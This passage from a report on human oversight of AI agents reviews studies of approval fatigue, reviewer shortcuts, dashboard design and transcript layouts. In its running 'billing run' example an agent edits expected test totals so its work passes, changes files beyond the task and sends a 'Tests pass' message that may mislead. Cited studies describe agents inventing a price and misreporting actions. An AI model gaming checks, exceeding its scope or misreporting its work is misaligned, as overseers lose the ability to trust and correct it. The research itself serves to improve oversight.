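- **Watching live.** They looked at the log or the agent's reasoning as it worked, and stopped it if necessary.
- **Review afterwards.** They read the changes, ran tests and asked for repairs.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards and rarely watched it live. When they did notice trouble during a run, it was often from a side effect, such as the agent taking unusually long. Some had found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, so they stopped it and started again with a better prompt. These developers mostly handed over small tasks that finished quickly, which made live monitoring easy to skip. Waiting until the end to review is riskier for an engineer whose agent runs for six hours.

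Developers took shortcuts even when they reviewed work afterwards. Many judged the agent's plan and assumed that the work had followed it, which is risky because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often drop planned steps. Developers also took passing tests as proof of correct code, and on that basis they would have accepted every silent defect in the experiment. They knew that this approach depended on the quality of the tests, and one argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent because they had no way to judge what it produced. One had shipped a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, after reading every line and deciding that it looked legitimate.

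The remaining shortcut was to skim. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers do this. Each asked an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. Most read the plan carefully, but once the agent started producing code, two looked around the room and another said the line that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script had, and only two could explain the first one. Four people on one task can't establish how common this is, and a reviewer doesn't need to know the number of functions to accept a working script. It is more telling that the engineers who saw a correct-looking spreadsheet stopped there, while the one who saw an inconsistent spreadsheet kept working on it.

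### A right answer by the wrong method

An agent can reach a correct-looking result by a bad procedure. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe an example from a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly's data for the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging those. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

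More thorough testing of the output would not have caught this, because the output was right, though it would probably have been wrong on the next set of flies. Most experiments score reviewers on whether the final product works, so they would count accepting this result as a success.

The laboratory's lead researcher had one kind of quick visual check that worked. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a plot of the two leg tips should show two waves that rise and fall in opposition. If it doesn't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong, and a biologist can see that in a second or two. But the plot still looks fine when every label is off by one video frame, which can happen when an agent passes data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. A glance at the plot catches only the errors that break the pattern. In much of the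 skimming that developers described, they had no such pattern to check against and relied on a sense that the output looked normal.

### Approving one action at a time

Many coding agents can ask for approval before they run a command or change a file, which in principle lets the overseer check each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

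Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, 720 of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automatic reviewer refused seven of those 720. If it was about right, a perfectly attentive person would also have approved about 99% of them. Users may reject a larger share of plans than of actions partly because plans come up less often and give them more to disagree with.

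Studies that plant a problem give better evidence of what reviewers miss. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking through quickly from the start. The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would not have damaged their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for software that approves actions automatically, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if people refused three times as often when working on their own projects,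 they would miss more than half of such commands.

People describe their own habits more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But most said they slowed down for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77%) and for unexpected requests (64%). One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

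Users can avoid approving each command by writing rules that let certain commands through, and about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have done so. Many of these rules are much broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows any command starting with "python" lets the agent run any Python program it writes. Trębacz and colleagues found this rule among a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what the user wants, because people also click "allow" when they are tired or running late.

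This makes it hard to interpret the rise in automatic approval as users of Claude Code gain experience. Anthropic notes that the tool asks for manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences. Others may have grown tired of the requests, and the logs look the same in both cases.

Permission requests also draw attention to whether an action is dangerous, when the problem may be that it is unrelated to the task. This weakness matters more for drift. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too, without exceeding its permissions. In the billing run, every edit from hour two to hour five is an ordinary change to a file, so an overseer who asked whether each one could do damage might approve them all. Asking whether each edit fits the task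 would work better, and two thirds of Salerno's respondents said they were less willing to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

### Delegating and failing to check

Reviewers can sometimes leave an agent's code unread without failing at their job. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues let agents run freely on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Another read every line of code that was to join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on someone knowing how it worked. The researchers defend "good enough" review as a necessary adaptation to systems that produce more than anyone can read. They have a point, since an overseer who repeats all of the agent's work gains nothing by delegating it.

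A little arithmetic helps to say when less checking is sensible. Suppose a problem is present with probability *p*, a given check would reveal it with probability *q*, and a missed problem would cost *L*. The check is worth its own cost *C* if

p × q × L > C

Suppose 2% of an agent's changes have a defect that takes ten hours to repair later. A check that catches half of these defects saves an average of six minutes per change, so it is barely worth doing if it takes five. A check that catches one in twenty saves only 36 seconds. In the experiment, rerunning the supplied example was often like the second check, because it took some time and had little chance of exposing the defect.

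A reviewer delegates reasonably when they know what they have left unchecked and can accept the consequences. Checking fails when they believe they have covered something they haven't. An engineer who reads "Tests pass" at the end of the billing run is delegating reasonably if they know the agent ran only the quick tests and they schedule the full suite to run overnight. If they think the message refers to the full suite, they have failed to check, even if they spent the same ten seconds on it. In 79% of the failures in the experiment, participants were confident that the code met all the requirements, so by this standard most were failures to check rather than deliberate trade-offs.

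People don't always know which of the two they are doing. In Dissanayake and colleagues' first round of interviews, one user called careless acceptance a problem of discipline rather than awareness, while another said that when busy they might not notice it.

### Making reviewers commit first

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer and make people think for themselves. In the best-known version, the reviewer has to record a judgement before seeing the AI's, and may revise it afterwards. Other versions show the AI's answer only after a delay or when the reviewer asks for it.

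Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people who made decisions with an AI's advice. People were less likely to follow wrong advice with the forcing designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Catalan and colleagues describe a more favorable response to a usability-testing tool that held back its suggestions until the analyst had studied the video of a test session. Analysts found this efficient and trusted the suggestions more, though more trust improves oversight only if the suggestions are reliable.

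These experiments involved single pieces of advice, whereas an agent hands over finished work, and the reviewer usually has no alternative answer to compare it with. The nearest equivalent would be for reviewers to write down what could have gone wrong, and what would reveal it, before they read the agent's closing message. This is meant to prevent failures like the 29 in which participants never examined a specific requirement, but Dissanayake and colleagues tested no interventions, so its effect on reviewers of agents is unknown.

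The dashboard would also have to ask for predictions sparingly. Nobody will write one down before each of 720 permission requests, and people who resent the delay may turn the feature off, as many have done with the requests themselves. It would be better to ask before reviewers approve a plan or accept finished work, since those decisions come up less often and more depends on them. In the billing run, the engineer might note that only the billing folder should change and that the invoice totals must stay the same. Nine more changed files in the payments service and two edited totals would then look wrong at once. The comparison takes seconds if the changed files and totals are on the screen, and far longer if the engineer has to find them in six hours of transcript.

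## How a display makes an abnormal state stand out

An engineer returning to the billing run might look at the screen for a few seconds before deciding what to open. Whether they notice the nine changed files in the payments service in that time depends partly on how vision works. Psychologists study this with visual search experiments, in which people look for a target among other items and the experimenter measures how much longer the search takes as more items are added.

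People find one red mark among green ones about as quickly in a crowded display as in a sparse one. They take longer to find a red vertical bar among red horizontal bars and green vertical ones, because neither its colour nor its orientation is unusual. According to the psychologist Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, people register simple features such as colour across the whole scene at once, but must attend to one place after another to tell which features belong together. *Categorical grouping is not required for guided conjunction search* puts the added search time at roughly 20 to 40 milliseconds per item. At that rate, 500 marks take 10 to 20 seconds to check, and 500 lines of text take far longer because the overseer has to read them.

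Knowing a feature of the target narrows the search. In an example from *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*, a driver who has forgotten where they parked a red car needs to check only the red cars. This helps an overseer less, because they often don't know what the problem will look like.

A dashboard can accidentally make an important action slow to find. Suppose colour shows the folder and shape shows the kind of action. The edits to the invoice tests in hour four might then be blue diamonds among many blue circles and many diamonds of other colours. The software records both the folder and the action, so it could instead give every edit to an existing test a colour that nothing else on the screen has. The designer would have to choose such combinations in advance and keep them few, because an odd item is harder to spot when its neighbours also differ from one another.

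### Noticing a mark and reading a value

In 1984, William Cleveland and Robert McGill measured how accurately people read numbers from graphs. *Let's Get Vysical* (2023) gives their ranking from most to least accurate: position on a common scale, position on separate identical scales, length, direction, angle, slope, area, volume, shading and colour saturation. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) criticises this line of research but accepts that the ranking largely held when Heer and Bostock repeated the experiments online. However, *The Risks of Ranking* (2022) describes a study in which the ranking failed when people had to compare averages of many points.

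Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested both reading and noticing with the same 105 people in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*. To test reading, they showed people a single mark without axes and asked them to estimate its value. To test noticing, they showed 20 marks for a tenth of a second and asked whether one was different. The reading errors below are percentages of the full scale, converted from the study's logarithmic scores. Random answers would give an error of about 27%.

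| What varies | Typical reading error | Noticing the odd mark |
|---|---|---|
| Position along a line | 8 to 9 | Strong |
| Tilt | 9 | Moderate |
| Length | 11 | Moderate |
| Colour saturation | 15 | Weak |
| Area | 19 | Best, at 92% |
| Lightness | 21 | Weak, 13 points below hue |
| Hue | Not tested | Close behind area |

People read length well but noticed an odd length only moderately often. They read area poorly but noticed an odd area more often. According to a curve fitted to their answers, people judged a square with a quarter of the maximum area to be more than half the maximum. A dashboard could therefore use bars from a shared baseline to show how much of its budget the agent has spent, and an unusual hue to mark a file it should not have touched. Showing both on one mark is risky, because people's accuracy at reading tilt fell almost to the level of guessing when the marks also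 varied in size.

The noticing scores are a best case. Participants knew which feature to watch for, all the other marks were identical, and each person had only three trials per feature. Larger marks also covered more of the screen, which may explain some of area's advantage.

### Showing the goals and limits of a process

Besides using colour and position well, a designer has to choose which values to show. Control rooms traditionally gave every sensor its own indicator. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, illustrate the weakness of this approach by describing a person who ties a shoe by typing commands to two robotic arms. The person can't see the shoe and has to rely on 15 meters that show the coordinates of the shoe, each lace and each arm. Even if every reading were correct, the person would struggle to tell that a lace had broken. A plain list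 of an agent's tool calls has a similar weakness because it doesn't show how each call relates to the job.

Ecological interface design displays the goals and limits of a process along with its readings. It is named after James Gibson's ecological psychology, which studied how people perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. The designer describes the work at several levels, so that a person can move up a level to see why something is there or down a level to see how it works.

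Vicente and Rasmussen applied the method to a simulated plant with two reservoirs. The operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep the reservoirs at 40 °C and 20 °C while supplying enough water. The right-hand column below extends their scheme to the billing run.

| Level | Reservoir plant | Billing run |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Enough water at the right temperature | Billing on the new database, with unchanged invoices |
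| Governing relations | Balances of mass and energy | Equal invoice totals from both databases |
| Functions | Heating, storing and supplying water | Copying tables, rewriting queries, testing |
| Components | Valves, pumps and heaters | Files, commands and test runs |
| Physical form | Location and appearance of the parts | Layout of the folders |

In hour five, the agent rewrites how the payments service retries failed charges. An overseer who follows the levels upward to learn why finds that the rewrite serves no purpose in the instruction. The agent made the change to match the new billing code, which nobody had asked it to do.

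### Shapes that deform when a relation breaks

In a configural display, several values form one shape, and the shape changes when the relation between the values changes. Vicente and Rasmussen built one from the equation for the volume of water in a reservoir:

dV/dt = (inflow − outflow) / ρ

Here V is the volume, the flows are in mass per second, and ρ is the density of water. A bar along the top of the figure represents inflow, a bar along the bottom represents outflow, and a line joins their ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the water level should stay the same. When outflow is greater, the figure widens towards the bottom, and the operator can see that the level should be falling.

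Suppose inflow and outflow are both 8 kilograms per second and the reservoir is 60% full. All three readings are normal. If the line is vertical but the level is falling, either water is leaving by a route that no meter covers or one of the instruments is wrong. Separate alarms on the three readings would not sound until the level fell below its limit.

Another common configural display plots readings along the spokes of a wheel, scaled so that normal values form a regular polygon. A high reading pushes one corner outward, which is easy to see. However, the polygon doesn't show how the readings should relate, so it would stay regular even if two readings that were each normal contradicted each other.

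### How ecological displays compare with conventional ones

*Integrated System Design* lists controlled experiments that support ecological displays in process control, aviation, neonatal intensive care and several other fields. *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision* summarises a nuclear-plant study in which an ecological display reduced operators' errors, reaction times and workload.

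*The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) compared an ecological display of a simulated pasteurisation plant with a conventional diagram. On average, operators were no better at diagnosis or control with the ecological display. Reising suggested that it had been designed with too little attention to what operators actually do.

Integration may also help more with understanding a fault than with noticing it. In 2000, Catherine Burns varied how closely a display placed related readings together in space and time. People detected sensor faults fastest with little integration, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most, according to Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) in *Ecological interface design*. An overseer might therefore need to see a plain flag first, and the integrated view after opening the flag.

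Borst and colleagues' own experiment is closer to supervising an agent, because participants had to judge automated advice. Sixteen people monitored a simulated system that proposed speeds and headings to keep aircraft apart. For a selected aircraft, the display drew a triangle over each set of speeds and headings that would bring it too close to another. One version linked each triangle to the aircraft responsible, while in the other, people had to work out the connection themselves. In complex traffic, people were significantly better at detecting and diagnosing bad position data with the links.

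They also tended to take control from the automation whether or not there was a fault. This could be useful caution or needless interference, and scoring only detected faults would not show which. An engineer who could see more of an agent's work might likewise keep interrupting it when it was going well.

### How nuclear operators change their own displays

Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, studied operators at two plants and found that their main difficulty was picking out and following up the changes that mattered among many that didn't. This contradicts a common assumption, which Roth describes in *Finishing the Interface Design*, that normal operation of a nuclear plant is placid and that monitoring it resembles a vigilance task.

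The operators coped by altering the control room. They made important readings more conspicuous, reduced meaningless changes, created information that the designers had not provided and used the panels as reminders. For example, an operator might leave a chart recorder's door open to remind themselves to check it, or move an alarm limit so that the alarm would sound when a tank reached a particular level. The two plants had different control-room interfaces, but their operators used similar strategies. The study examined working habits and did not measure how many more faults the changes helped operators catch.

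An overseer's dashboard should allow the same kind of alteration. In the billing run, the engineer may look at the edited date function in hour two and decide the edit was necessary. They should then be able to quiet that mark and ask for an alert if the agent changes any expected invoice total. Quieting should apply only to that edit, not to the whole file, since the agent could edit the file again for a worse reason.

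### Problems in the order of events

A control-room display mainly shows the present state of a plant, whereas an agent's record is a sequence of events. Sometimes each event is ordinary and the problem is their order. A failed test, an edit to that test and a pass are each routine, but in that order they may mean that the agent changed the test so that its work would pass.

Event-sequence displays draw such records along a time axis. An early example is LifeLines, which researchers at the University of Maryland developed in the 1990s for medical and other personal histories. LifeLines shows each treatment or illness as a horizontal bar and groups bars of the same kind in one band of the screen. A similar display of the billing run could put test results in one band and edits to tests in another, so the overseer could see an edit between a failure and a pass.

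Some displays instead merge many sequences into a tree. Sequences that begin the same way share a branch, and a wider branch represents more sequences. An engineer could cut the billing run at each failed test and compare what the agent did next. If it edited the code after 40 failures and the test after two, the tree would have a wide branch for the code edits and a narrow one for the test edits.

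This layout gives the least space to the branch that matters most. A designer could correct that by listing rare branches first, or by giving any edit to a failed test its own color. But rare steps are often harmless. For example, an agent may copy the old tables only once in a migration. And if the agent had rewritten 30 tests, that branch would be thick and look normal. Frequency can help overseers decide where to look, but they still need the agent's instruction to judge what they find.

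### One screen for the billing run

*The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time* describes a nuclear simulation whose main screen shows the status of the safety goals at the top left, key readings beside it, and cooling water supply and demand underneath. A similar screen for the billing run might contain the panels below. The budget, the number of tests, and the number of past invoices are invented for this example.

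| Panel | Goal or limit | State after hour six | How the screen shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Changes only in the billing folder | 15 files changed elsewhere: 1 shared, 5 in accounts, 9 in payments | One square per changed file, orange if outside billing |
| Tests | All 400 tests, as written at the start | 58 run unchanged, 2 run after edits, 340 not run | One bar with three sections |
| Invoices | Same total from both databases | 37 of 1,000 past invoices differ | One mark per mismatch |
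| Budget | $50 | $31 spent | A bar against a fixed limit |
| Requirements | Four | 1 met, 1 broken, 1 in doubt, 1 open | The instruction's own words, with a status beside each |

The requirement "Change only what the move requires" is in doubt because an edit outside the billing folder may still be necessary. The requirement for the full test suite is still open. An engineer reading this screen would have good reason to question the closing message before accepting "Tests pass".

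The invoice panel has to subtract the old totals from the new ones and show how many invoices differ. If it drew the totals as side-by-side bars joined by a line that slopes when they differ, the line would look level for a one-cent error on a $100 invoice. That error is 0.01%, and Lee and colleagues cite thresholds of 2 to 8% for noticing a difference in spatial and colour properties. A count of mismatches makes the error visible, and it suits an instruction that asks for exactly the same invoices.

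Perception experiments directly support the orange squares and the budget bar, although the participants looked at simple marks and knew what to look for. The choice to show goals and limits and the invoice comparison both rest on an analogy with control rooms. The list of requirements is meant to prevent the most common failure in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, though they did not test such a list. To find out whether the whole screen helps, researchers would have to measure overseers' hits and false alarms with and without it.

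The screen would also suit some decisions better than others. In *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) point out that a pilot avoiding a mountain needs different information from a pilot planning the rest of a flight. They conclude that designers must choose which time spans a display will support, and that nobody had yet designed an integrated vehicle display that supports several. The billing screen helps an engineer judge the whole run, but it would help little in deciding whether to approve the next command. It would also need trend charts to show how gradually each value had changed.

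### Tasks without physical laws

The laws of conservation of mass and energy hold in a power plant even during a breakdown its designers never imagined. Vicente and Rasmussen rely on this because an operator can still reason from those laws when normal procedures no longer apply. A software migration has no such laws. The agent's edit to the date function crosses the billing folder's boundary, but the billing tests fail without the edit, so the boundary may have been wrong.

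The objection is right about that boundary, but physical laws are only one kind of constraint that Vicente and Rasmussen's displays show. The others include the system's purposes and the limits its builders gave it. An agent's task also has purposes, given in its instruction, and limits, set by its permissions and budget. Some tasks even have relations as exact as a mass balance. The rows the agent copied and the rows it rejected should add up to the rows in the old table. If they don't, something is wrong, whatever reason the agent gives. A file outside the billing folder should get a weaker mark that prompts the overseer to ask why.

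Ecological displays have also done well in experiments on information retrieval and military command, according to *Integrated System Design*. Physical laws explain much less of that work than they do of a power plant, so the method doesn't depend entirely on physics. But someone has to analyse the work first. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), by a contributor to the method, describes it as a process for exploring a kind of work, with no standard form, so a designer can't skip the analysis by copying the funnel.

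That is a practical difficulty for agents because a plant may run for decades with the same display, while the billing run lasts six hours. Templates could spread the effort over recurring tasks, such as database migrations. A language model could also use the instruction to draft a list of limits, which the engineer would then correct. But if both missed a requirement, the screen would look complete even though that requirement was missing.

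Vicente and Rasmussen argued that analysis should determine what a display contains, and experiments should determine only how it looks. This is reasonable when the analysis is based on thermodynamics. For an agent's task, the list of important values is partly a guess, so experiments need to test the content too.

Open-ended work is harder still. If an agent investigates a research question, a screen can show its spending and the files it may change, but no balance will show whether its conclusion follows from its data. The objection largely holds for that kind of task, and the overseer has to read the agent's argument.

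### When a sensor fails

A display that combines readings can also include their errors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Command and Control* describes a nuclear plant where a relief valve stuck open and let reactor coolant flow into a tank. The rising pressure pushed down the float in the tank's level gauge. The reading fell from 52%, before the operators turned on the shutdown cooling system, to −9%, below empty. The operators took about three hours to recognise that the reactor was losing coolant. They then stopped the leak within ten minutes, after about 16,570 gallons had escaped.

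A display with a marked lower limit would have made it obvious that −9% was impossible. A mass balance might also have shown that the readings were inconsistent. Neither would have shown that the gauge was faulty, because a wrong reading and a real loss of water can distort the figure in the same way.

Borst and colleagues report that, in several experiments, operators did not keep trusting an ecological display when its data were wrong, though researchers had worried that they would. The quality of the instruments still mattered. In Reising's pasteurisation plant, the ecological display seemed to support diagnosis when dedicated sensors supplied its higher-level values. When software calculated those values from sensors further away, the display still helped operators detect faults and reason about them, but they diagnosed them less accurately.

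The air-traffic display shows how an independent reading can help. It took aircraft positions from radar but drew its triangles from data that the aircraft broadcast. That data can be wrong by up to 7.5 nautical miles, which is more than the required separation of 5. A wrong position shifts a triangle and can open a gap that looks safe. Controllers can catch the error because the triangle no longer points to the aircraft on the radar screen, but beyond 50 nautical miles the mismatch is too small to see. A second instrument also does not guarantee a good response. *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure* (Youmans and Ohlsson, 2005) found that trained people adapted poorly when a redundant instrument failed.

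For the billing screen, the sensors are the test results, the file comparison and the invoice comparison. The agent can alter some of these, whereas a pump can't alter its pressure gauge. In hour four, the agent made a failing check pass by changing the two expected totals. The dashboard should therefore keep the original tests where the agent can't edit them and run those copies itself. It should also find changed files by comparing the folders with their starting state, since the action log may not list files that a script changed.

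Missing data needs its own appearance. The 340 tests that did not run should be grey, since green would make them look like passes and red like failures. The screen should also show the time of the last update. If the file comparison stopped working in hour four, the panel would still show six orange squares at the end of hour six, when there should be 15, and without that time the engineer would have no reason to doubt it.

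## How to lay out one long transcript

An orange square on the billing screen directs the engineer to a file, but they have to open the transcript to learn why the agent changed it. The simplest layout lists every step in order. This omits nothing, but few engineers want to read six hours of entries. A designer can instead group the steps and describe each group in a sentence. This makes the run quick to read, but the sentence may leave out the one detail that was wrong. For example, "Resolved rounding differences in two invoice tests" would be a fair summary of hour four, and few engineers would see a need to open that group and read its steps.

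Many designers combine the two by following computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's rule, which *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) quotes as "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The overseer sees an outline of the whole run, narrows it to the part of interest and opens the full entries only there. This works if something in the outline gives them a reason to open the right part.

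### What people gain from an outline

ReTrace displays a language model's written reasoning, without tool calls. Felder and colleagues compared three layouts with 18 people: plain text, nested boxes that grouped the text into phases, and a timeline of the same phases. People described the model's strategy better with either visual layout (a median score of 1.5 out of 2, against 1 for plain text). The visual layouts helped less consistently with finding a single step. When asked where the model became confident of its answer, 13 people were right with the boxes, 11 with plain text and 8 with the timeline.

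The timeline also squeezes short, important phases because long ones take up most of its width, as the researchers acknowledge. If the agent in the billing run spent one minute editing the two expected totals, that minute would be about three pixels wide on a six-hour timeline of 1,200 pixels.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a tool for debugging coding agents that keeps events in order but shortens each one. A language model writes one sentence per event, focusing on what differs from the previous event. Clicking on the sentence opens the full message, and a panel beside it lists the changes to the code after each step. Twelve people looked for bugs in the software around two agents, six with the tool and six with raw logs. They found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts with the tool and 2 of 12 without it. The two groups scored almost the same (67% and 64%) on general questions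 about what an agent had done.

In one of those bugs, an agent tried to edit a file and received a message that the edit had succeeded, but the file never changed. People could see this in AgentStepper because no code change appeared after the step. A better summary of the log would not have helped, since the log itself was wrong. This suggests that some of the benefit came from showing code changes. Hutter and Pradel credit both the summaries and the code changes, and their experiment can't separate the two effects.

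A more drastic approach is to remove most of the steps. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, labelled 96 runs by web agents and found that only 3 of the 12 steps in an average run contained evidence for the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their tool shows only the web pages that support the answer, with the relevant parts highlighted and the agent's filters still applied. In a test with 14 people, those who reached the right verdict took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with a display of the answer, source links and all the steps. Their confidence was also higher with HANSEL, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.8. Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% with the other display, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was small, as was Zhao and colleagues' eight-person comparison of AgentGUI with another dashboard, but the most detailed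 work on transcript layout also found that people became faster and more confident without clearly becoming more accurate.

### Flowchart, citations or a checklist

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft Research, each with 12 participants who worked for a large technology company. Magentic-UI's normal display lists the agent's plan and every action, with summaries in between and screenshots alongside.

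In the first study, people used this display while the agent worked on three jobs at once. They could correct the agent at any time, yet 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One job was to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save money for a family of four. In six attempts the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another job, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket held two. Many participants complained that the text was long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

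The researchers then designed three shorter layouts. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, had to decide whether the output of a finished run was correct. The full transcript was always available beside the shorter version.

| Layout | What it shows | Right about wrong outputs | Right about correct outputs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
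| Citation | A written answer with reasons, where underlined phrases open the supporting screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification's apparently clear advantage may come from differences between the tasks, because each layout had its own three, two with a wrong output and one with a correct output. The flowchart's tasks may have contained harder errors. The percentages also come from small samples, with 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23 on the wrong outputs, and 11, 10 and 12 out of 12 on the correct ones. On some tasks the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a right answer.

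The case for citations over the flowchart is weaker once false alarms are counted. People caught more errors with citations but also doubted the correct output more often, so d′, the signal detection measure of how well they told wrong outputs from correct ones, is about 1.0 for citations and 1.1 for the flowchart. They raised no false alarms with the specification, so d′ can't be calculated directly, but counting half a false alarm gives about 2.1, well above the other two. People also spent longer with the specification and turned to the full transcript eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for citations. Some of the specification's advantage may come from that extra reading, which people did partly because its checklist alone left them unsure how the run had unfolded.

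Participants ranked the specification first for general preference and the flowchart last of the three. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, first place went to the original Magentic-UI transcript, which they disliked reading but thought they needed.

### Faster and surer, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full transcript. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the outcome was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. The researchers had twelve new participants judge outputs with this interface and with a copy of the original display, and balanced the tasks across the two.

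Accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one. Each figure covers 48 verdicts, so the difference is two verdicts. The table below breaks down the verdicts, using counts calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
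| Confidence when accepting a correct output (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of errors as before, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. But people found errors about 40 seconds sooner, which matters to someone with many runs to review.

The change in confidence is more troubling. People using the original display felt less sure when they accepted a wrong output than when they accepted a correct one, so a manager could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. That difference disappeared with the new interface.

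The study had only twelve participants, too few to settle any of these questions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the effect could be a moderate loss or a large gain. The interval for the time taken to find errors also includes zero (−1.54 to 0.12). For confidence in wrongly accepted outputs, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the effect could be negligible or very large. The confidence calculation treats every verdict as independent, although one person could supply two of them.

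The experiment may also have hidden some benefit of the new interface. Participants had a web browser, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the two displays. Few people would do that in everyday use.

The researchers wrote the checklists and highlighted the screenshots by hand. This avoided the mistakes an automatic version would make, so a working product might do worse. But they also followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a green check mark even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Readers could easily take that mark for a verified result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green marks raised confidence, and one participant said the system seemed "100% confident" because of them. The experiment compared whole interfaces, so it can't show how much the marks contributed. A direct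 test would give people the same checklist with and without them.

For now, it seems sensible to keep the green mark for requirements that software has checked independently of the agent, and to label the others "agent reports done", so that the display doesn't make the agent's reports look more certain than they are.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

Participants in the second study who wrongly accepted an output often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, because it had visited a sensible website, searched for the right thing and compared the options, much as they would have done. Reviewing the process this way can catch a bad plan, but most of the errors were in how the agent carried out a good one. For example, a flowchart box labelled "Find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or made it up.

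A little probability shows how weak this evidence is. After seeing that a process looks reasonable,

odds that the output is correct = earlier odds × P(looks reasonable if correct) / P(looks reasonable if wrong)

Suppose 95% of correct runs and 80% of faulty ones look reasonable in summary. An overseer who was 50% confident that a run was correct should be only 54% confident after seeing a reasonable summary. If the run instead passed a check that 95% of correct runs and only 10% of faulty ones pass, the overseer's confidence should rise to 90%. The first pair of numbers is probably more realistic for a summary of the process, because language models write plausible accounts of both good and bad work.

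*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured the persuasive effect of explanations using exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most participants could not solve. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation with the model's answers, half of which were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
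|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 60% |
| The model's full reasoning | 54% | 75% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 51% | 66% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 58% | 74% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 47% | 68% |

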